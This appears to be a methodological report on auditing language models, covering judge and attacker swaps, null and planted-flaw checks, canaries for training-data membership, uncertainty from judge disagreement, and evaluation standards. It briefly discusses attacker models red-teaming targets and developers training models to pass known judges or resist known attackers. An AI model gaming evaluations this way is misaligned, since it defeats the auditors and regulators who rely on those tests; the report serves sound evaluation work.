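A swap test repeats the audit on the same items but replaces one of the auditor's models, preferably with one from another developer. Everything else stays fixed, including the target's version and settings. Changing the judge takes little work, because the new judge can grade the saved answers. Changing the paraphraser or attacker means querying the target again, so a full swap takes about as much work as the first audit.

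The auditor should compare the two results item by item. Suppose two judges grade the same 200 answers. Judge A flags 60, judge B flags 44, and 40 answers appear on both lists. The judges therefore disagree on 24 answers, 20 that only A flags and 4 that only B flags. Their rates differ by 8 percentage points, and the standard error of that difference is

$$\frac{\sqrt{(20+4)-(20-4)^2/200}}{200} = 0.024.$$

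The 95% interval runs from about 3 to 13 points. If the auditor treated the two rates as coming from separate samples, the interval would run from −1 to 17, and the auditor could mistake the difference for chance.

The auditor can get a paired interval for an AUROC by resampling. In a test on books, this means drawing books at random with replacement, calculating the AUROC for both paraphrasers on the same draw, and repeating a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences form the interval. The auditor has to draw whole books because paragraphs from the same book resemble each other. Such an interval would have shown how much of the change in the O'Reilly swap results was due to chance.

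If two auditor models give very different results, the result depends on the choice of model, but the difference doesn't show which model is right. Agreement between them is weaker evidence of a correct result than it seems, because two models, especially closely related ones, can make the same mistake.

### Null targets and known positives

A null-target check runs the whole audit on a model that lacks the property in question. Any signal must then come from the auditor's models or from the choice of items. For example, Lu and colleagues' null targets scored close to 0.5, which made the higher scores of their real students more credible.

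The amount of work depends on how hard a null target is to find. For a text published last month, any model with an earlier training cutoff will do. For an old book, the auditor may have to train a model or find one with fully documented training data. In a safety audit, the auditor can replace the target with a script that returns refusals and harmless articles whatever the prompt. The true attack success rate is then zero, so every recorded success is a false positive from the judge. This takes very little work, but a real target's harmless answers may be harder to grade than the script's.

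A few clean results don't prove that false alarms are rare. An audit with a 10% false alarm rate still has a 4% chance of producing no false alarms in 30 independent null runs, since $0.9^{30} \approx 0.04$.

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) describes a deeper problem for audits of closed models. To know the false positive rate for a disputed text, the auditor would need to know how the target would have behaved if its developer had left that text out. Measuring this directly would mean retraining the target many times without the text. A null target from another developer is only a rough substitute.

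Running the test on the real target with other unseen texts doesn't reliably show how often it gives false positives, even if those texts have the same date as the disputed one. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a model that never trained on the disputed text has a 50% chance of predicting it well, but always predicts other unseen texts badly. An auditor who measured false positives on the other texts would find none, although the test would wrongly accuse the developer half the time.

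In a known-positive check, the auditor plants something that the audit should find, as Liu and Yang did with flaws in clinical models. In a memorization audit, the auditor can fine-tune an open model on texts similar to the disputed ones and see whether the test detects them. In a safety audit, the auditor can weaken an open model's safety training and see whether the attacker finds the weakness. If the audit misses what the auditor planted, its failure to find anything in the real target is weak evidence that there is nothing to find.

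Building the planted cases takes the most work, and a small number of them gives only a rough detection rate. If an audit finds nine of ten planted flaws, the 95% interval for its detection rate runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. Planted problems may also be easier to find than natural ones. On a closed target, the auditor can use only texts that the developer almost certainly trained on, such as the US Constitution, as test cases. The web contains so many copies of the Constitution that detecting it is weak evidence that the audit would detect a book the target may have seen once.

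### Checking the judge on the target's own answers

To use the correction formula for judge errors, the auditor needs human labels for a random sample of each target's answers. The labelers should not see the judge's verdicts, and the sample has to include answers the judge did not flag, because checking only flagged answers would not reveal the harmful ones the judge missed. Suppose the judge leaves 900 of 1,000 answers unflagged. If people check a random 100 of these and find two harmful ones, the judge has probably missed about 18 in total.

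Measuring a specificity of about 90% to within 5 percentage points takes roughly 140 labelled harmless answers. An audit of six targets would therefore need over 800 labels for specificity alone, and more if some attacks change the style of the answers. Labelling can be expensive when only a specialist can tell whether, say, instructions for growing a pathogen would work.

Human labels show how often the judge disagrees with people, but people also disagree about what counts as harmful. The auditor can measure that disagreement by having two people label each answer independently. If they often disagree, the auditor needs a clearer definition of harm before looking for a better judge.

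### Adding the spread between models to the margin of error

Most audits report only sampling error, which comes from testing a limited number of items. An auditor with a panel of models can add the variation between them. If $M$ models have results with standard deviation $s$, the standard error of their average is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{s^2}{M} + \text{SE}_{\text{sampling}}^2}.$$

The sampling term isn't divided by $M$ because all the models work on the same items.

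Suppose three judges grade the same 400 answers and flag 20%, 26% and 35% of them. The average is 27%, with a sampling error of 2.2 percentage points. The judges' rates have a standard deviation of 7.5 points, so the combined standard error is $\sqrt{7.5^2/3 + 2.2^2} = 4.9$ points, more than twice the sampling error. An auditor who used only one of the judges would have a combined standard error of $\sqrt{7.5^2 + 2.2^2} = 7.9$ points. Testing 40,000 answers would cut the sampling error to 0.2 points, but the combined standard error for three judges would still be 4.4 points.

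Three judges are too few to measure the spread well. If judges' rates follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half to over six times the observed value, or from 4 to 47 points in this example. With ten judges, it would run from 0.7 to 1.8 times the observed value. The usual multiplier of 1.96 is therefore too small for three judges. A standard adjustment raises it to about 3.1 here, which gives a result of 27% ± 15 points. This result still assumes that the judges are a random sample of those the auditor could have used. If all three came from one model family, the true uncertainty could be larger.

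In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) applied a more detailed version of this calculation to AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Three judges graded 141 answers from four models. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 44% of the variance in the average safety score. The total rose to 73% when their disagreements over particular answers and their different reactions to the grading prompt's wording were included. In this test and another on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones.

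More data can make such an error worse. Messing also had judges pick winners in head-to-head comparisons of chatbots. With 2,000 comparisons, a nominal 95% interval from a single judge and prompt contained the average across all judges and prompts only 78% of the time, because the interval had narrowed around that one judge's result.

The spread isn't always this large. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), three judges from different developers agreed closely, and grading accounted for at most 0.18 percentage points of variation, less than asking the target again did. According to the paper, this probably depends on the number of judges and the detail of the grading instructions. The same three judges graded everything, so the figure seems to measure only how much one panel's scores vary when it repeats the grading, and a different panel could still have given different scores. A small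 pilot with several judges would help an auditor decide how many the main audit needs.

Messing's calculation measures how consistent the judges are, not whether they are right, and has no term for a judge that is stricter with one target than with another.

When an audit uses several attacker models, the share of requests on which at least one succeeds is more useful than their average success rate. If three attackers succeed on 20%, 26% and 35% of requests, the target is vulnerable on at least 35%. The combined share may be higher, which would give a better lower bound. The auditor should report it with each attacker's own rate and the total number of attempts.

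An auditor should choose the panel before seeing the results. If three judges differ only by chance, reporting just the highest rate inflates the result by 0.85 standard deviations on average, or about 6 points in the example above.

### Inserted texts with a known false positive rate

Some audits, such as those that use canaries, don't need a baseline model. A canary is a randomly chosen text that someone inserts into data so that an auditor can later test whether a model trained on it. Suppose a news publisher draws one code at random from a list of 1,000 and hides it in an article's web page. Later, the auditor measures how well the target predicts each of the 1,000 codes. If the published code is among the ten that the target predicts best, the auditor concludes that the target trained on it.

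If the target had never seen the code, its predictions could not depend on which one the publisher drew. The published code would then have at most a 10 in 1,000 chance of being in the top ten. In general, if $N$ is the number of codes and the auditor accepts the top $k$,

$$\text{false positive rate} \leq \frac{k}{N}.$$

The other 999 codes provide the baseline, so the auditor needs neither a reference model nor a null target. The limit holds no matter how unusual the target is.

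The code has to be meaningless, because people might repeat a meaningful one. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling had drawn the name "Harry Potter" at random from a list that also included "Leo Osborne". A model that never trained on the books would still assign a higher probability to the published name, because many other pages mention it. Unpublished drafts are also a poor baseline, because other writers may have quoted or discussed the final version.

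A single code seen once may leave too weak a trace to detect, but the auditor can combine results from many codes. Suppose the publisher puts a separate random code in each of 20 articles, and the auditor checks whether each code ranks in the top 10% of its own list. If the model was not trained on the articles, about two codes should rank that high by chance, and the probability that eight or more would is about 0.04%.

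This method requires the rights holder to insert the codes before the developer collects the data and to keep a trustworthy record of the random draw. It can't help with books already in circulation. The developer also has to offer an interface that returns probabilities for text the auditor supplies. If the auditor has to estimate those probabilities with a surrogate, the test still has a known false positive rate, but it may miss the code if the surrogate is poor. A developer could also remove hidden text when cleaning its data, so failing to detect a canary doesn't show that the developer left the article out.

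*Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) proposes a related test that compares the target's average log probability on canaries with its average on matched controls. If the controls are slightly harder to predict than the canaries, the test will produce false positives more often than its stated rate, a problem that a poor reference model can also cause. Choosing canaries and controls at random from the same list would prevent this.

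A watermark spreads the random signal through the text. The rights holder uses a secret random key to favour some words over others, and the auditor later looks for that preference in the target. Zhang and colleagues cite work that reliably detected watermarks covering as little as 5% of the training text. The rights holder usually needs a language model to add the watermark, but a test based on the random key does not depend on that model's style. A drawback is that watermarking changes the published text. *Leave No TRACE* (2025) warns that artificial trap passages, too, can make text less readable and reduce the performance of models trained on it.

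Developers can also insert canaries to measure how much their own models memorize. The choice of canary then matters as much as the choice of reference model does elsewhere. In *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small models on data with 1,000 canaries, which made up less than 0.003% of the tokens. On one Qwen model, a simple test detected 4.2% of members at a 1% false positive rate with an earlier kind of canary, and 49.6% with better canaries.

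Some of the strongest canaries ended in a new token that appeared nowhere else in the data. Only someone who controls the model's vocabulary can add such a token. Another kind ended in a token to which a model assigned a low probability, so designing it still required an auditor's model. Panda and colleagues warn that developers who use poorly designed canaries will systematically underestimate how much their models reveal. Fixing the false positive rate by design therefore doesn't make a negative result trustworthy.

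### Long extracted passages and wider access

If a target reproduces a long passage word for word, the auditor hardly needs a baseline. Zhang and colleagues list three conditions that earlier work used to rule out coincidence. The passage should be long (for example, 50 tokens) and hard to predict, and the prompt should be short or random-looking so that it doesn't reveal the passage.

An auditor may use a reference model to estimate how predictable the passage is, but the choice of model hardly affects the conclusion. If a model that never saw the passage has a perplexity of 4 on it, its chance of producing all 50 tokens is $4^{-50}$, or less than one in $10^{30}$. If another reference model gives a perplexity of 2, the chance is still only about one in $10^{15}$. The auditor has to multiply this by the number of prompts tried, but even after a million prompts the chance would be about one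 in a billion. In a test based on small differences in perplexity, switching between two reference models that differ this much could reverse the result.

Extraction requires little from the developer beyond ordinary access, although filters that block copyrighted text can prevent it. The rights holder only has to supply the original. But many training texts can't be extracted, so a failed attempt is weak evidence that the model didn't train on the text. A successful extraction, like a high DE-COP score, doesn't show where the model got the text.

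Wider access can make some of the auditor's models unnecessary. If the developer returns probabilities for any text the auditor supplies, the auditor doesn't need a surrogate to estimate them. With access to the weights, the auditor can use the target itself to prepare attacks. If the developer allows it, the auditor can search the training data for the disputed text. This would answer most membership questions better than any statistical test, if the searchable data is complete and includes reworded copies.

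Even an auditor with full access to a model makes choices that affect the result. To measure how strongly a model's decisions depend on gender, Cyberey and colleagues first used a separate set of texts to find the model's internal representation of gender. Another set might give a somewhat different representation. An auditor with access to the weights should therefore repeat the test with other sets of texts, much as a black-box auditor repeats a test with different models of their own.

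Developers have legitimate reasons to limit access, including trade secrets and the privacy of people in the training data. They could let auditors work on the developer's secure systems, or run an agreed search and return only the matches. In the second case, the auditor has to trust the developer to run the search honestly. Known-positive checks, which search for texts that both sides agree are in the data, would reduce that problem.

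### What standards and guidance require

The most detailed guidance for outside evaluators is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The Network brings together nine countries and the European Union, and published the document in July 2026. Its wording distinguishes between what evaluators "should" do and what they "may" consider:

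| Topic | What the Network's guidance contains |
|---|---|
| Validating judges | Evaluators should compare a judge with human judgements on a representative sample, and check its bias and calibration |
| Varying judges | Evaluators may consider several judges or grading rubrics and measure their agreement |
| Naming and versions | Evaluators should record the model version, provider, code version and scoring configuration, and keep the judge's logs |
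| Uncertainty | Evaluators should report standard errors or intervals |
| Attacker models and auditing agents | Outside its scope, along with other tests of safeguards, agents and behavioural tendencies |
| Paraphrasers and reference models | No guidance |

The requirement on versions doesn't explicitly mention the judge, although a careful evaluator would include it in the scoring configuration. Evaluators must keep these records, but the guidance doesn't require them to publish a list of the models they used. It also doesn't call for them to include disagreement between judges in their intervals.

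The Network advises evaluators to use the same graders for every model, so that differences in grading don't affect the comparison. A grader's error rates can still differ between models, so the guidance would be stronger if the Network also advised collecting a separate human-labelled sample from each model.

The guidance recommends that evaluators adjust prompts and other parts of the test on one set of items and report results on another. If auditors applied this rule to their own models, they would avoid the common error of choosing a judge or attacker after seeing the final results. The guidance also describes preregistration (documenting the planned experiments before testing begins) as best practice.

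The Network's guidance builds on AI 800-2, a draft by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that sets out voluntary practices for choosing benchmarks, running evaluations, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST released the draft on January 30, 2026 and accepted comments until March 31. Its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, does not mention judge models, but the Network refers evaluators to the draft for more detail on scoring. Because AI 800-2 deals with automated benchmarks, it is much more relevant to judges than to attackers that adapt to the target or models that provide a baseline for memorization. NIST plans guidelines for other kinds of evaluation.

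A companion report, AI 800-3, recommends statistical models for measuring uncertainty. NIST demonstrates them with 22 language models on three benchmarks. According to Messing, the method separates variation between questions from variation in repeated answers to the same question. The three benchmarks have known right answers, so the demonstration doesn't need a judge. An auditor could extend the method by adding the judge as another source of variation, as Messing did.

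NIST's more general work on AI testing is at an earlier stage. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) presents a draft method that organisations can use to design their own assessments, and NIST is accepting comments on it until October 6. A separate NIST proposal for a formal testing standard was still an outline when the agency described its progress.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has more legal weight. Developers can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act, or they can show this another way. The European Commission's enforcement powers begin on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). In a statement on the same site, the chairs who drafted the safety chapter said they assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

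Three of the chapter's provisions on model evaluations bear on the auditor's models:

- Evaluations have to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, as the Network's guidance notes.
- Methods for drawing out a model's abilities have to be at least state of the art and match the capabilities of people who might misuse it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).
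- Independent outside evaluators have to test the model, unless it is similarly safe to one that already complies or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. The reference article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* summarises these exemptions.

An attacker model that is much weaker than the people who might misuse the target can't meet the second provision. The chapter's opening principles, in *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), allow a less advanced method only if it can conclusively rule out systemic risk, and a failed attack by a weak model can't do that. Reproducibility requires a record of the judge and its version, since nobody could repeat the grading without it. But these conclusions are inferences from general aims. The three provisions don't specify how accurate a judge has to be, how many attackers to try or what to publish about them.

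In August 2026, the cybersecurity body CREST launched a standard and accreditation for firms that test the security of AI systems (Tarre, 2026, *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*). This helps buyers assess whether a firm has the necessary expertise, but they would still need to know which attacker and judge models the firm used in a particular test.

### Requirements and the evidence for them

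The cases in the earlier sections support some possible requirements better than others:

| What an audit report could disclose | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Name, version, provider, prompts and settings of every auditor's model | Swaps of paraphrasers, references, attackers, judges and auditing agents | Strong, from many studies |
| The judge's error rates on each target's own answers | Chouldechova and colleagues, Fiedler, *A Coin Flip for Safety* | Strong |
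| The attacker's capability and number of attempts | Panfilov and colleagues, Kurakin and colleagues, Wallace and colleagues | Strong |
| How often the attacker refused or failed to write a usable prompt | Slater and colleagues, *Learning to Attack and Defend* | Moderate |
| Results with a second model family, with a paired interval | Swaps in several roles | Strong that results can change, but no study shows how many families are enough |
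| Results on a null target | Lu and colleagues, Liu and Yang | Moderate |
| Results on a known positive | Liu and Yang for planted flaws, Panda and colleagues for planted texts | One study of each kind |
| Results from at least three judges | Messing | One study for the size of the benefit |
| Use of a judge from a different family than the target | Fiedler | Weak |

Standards could reasonably require the first three items now. These items need little further research, because an auditor already has the first and third and knows how to measure the second. Standards should require a second model family whenever the result supports an accusation or a decision to release a model. The auditor could leave it out of a routine test if a pilot showed that the choice of model made little difference.

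The evidence for requiring a fixed number of judges is much weaker. Messing projects that three judges and three versions of the prompt would lower the standard error by 49%, compared with one of each, at nine times the cost. The projection comes from one small sample of answers, and MLCommons, which publishes the benchmark, funded the work. Requiring three judges for every audit could also encourage auditors to choose three similar ones.

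Null-target checks deserve wider use than the number of studies suggests, because their logic doesn't depend on any one experiment. The same is true of known-positive checks, which apply to negative results. Evidence is still missing on how closely the planted cases have to resemble real ones.

### Objections to disclosure and further checks

Cost is a serious objection for small auditors, and the Network's guidance doesn't specify which practices they should prioritize. But many checks don't need the full set of items. At the disagreement rate in the two-judge example above, about 140 answers would give an 80% chance of detecting an 8-point difference. An auditor could start with a sample of that size and pay for a full swap only if the difference was large enough to change the conclusion.

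Auditors can also reduce error by spending the same budget differently. In Messing's safety test, grading fewer answers with more judges would lower the standard error by 9% at no extra cost. The full design, with five prompts, three judges and eight repetitions, would cost 120 times as much as the basic one but improve on the design with three judges and three prompts by only about 5%. Repeating the same judge is therefore a poor use of money when the judges disagree with one another.

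Secrecy is a harder problem because a developer that knows which judge or attacker an auditor uses could train its model to satisfy that judge or resist that attacker. Cyberey and colleagues warn more generally that developers can train for the tests they expect without fixing the underlying problem. An auditor can delay publishing these details until the audit is over, but the developer could still prepare its next model for the same tools.

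An auditor could publish the identity of most of its models and keep one in reserve. If the target does much better with the published models than with the reserve, its developer may have trained it against them. The auditor could give the reserve model's details to a regulator or a second auditor in confidence, so that someone can check the test without compromising it. Complete secrecy would require everyone to trust the auditor.

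Companies also retire models, so a later auditor may be unable to repeat an audit even with the exact version number. With saved prompts, answers and judge logs, others can check the original grading using a new judge, but they can't tell how the retired judge would have graded a new target. To keep results comparable over time, the auditor can include at least one open-weight model and save a copy of its weights. Before a closed judge is retired, the auditor can have the old and new judges grade the same answers to measure the effect of the change.

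A model may behave differently even if its name hasn't changed. The Network warns that providers can serve the same model with different settings or at lower numerical precision, which can change its abilities. Auditors therefore need to record the model's version, provider and date, and to regrade a small fixed set of answers before each new audit.

The last objection is that detailed reports could help people misuse AI systems. Working attack prompts are dangerous to publish while the target remains vulnerable, and a judge's logs may contain harmful answers, but none of the disclosures in the table requires publishing either. The auditor can publish the attacker's name, the number of attempts and the success rates, and send the prompts to the developer. Naming an especially effective attacker could still help someone choose a tool. If that risk is serious, the auditor can publish the attacker's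 measured capability and give its name only to reviewers who need to repeat the test.
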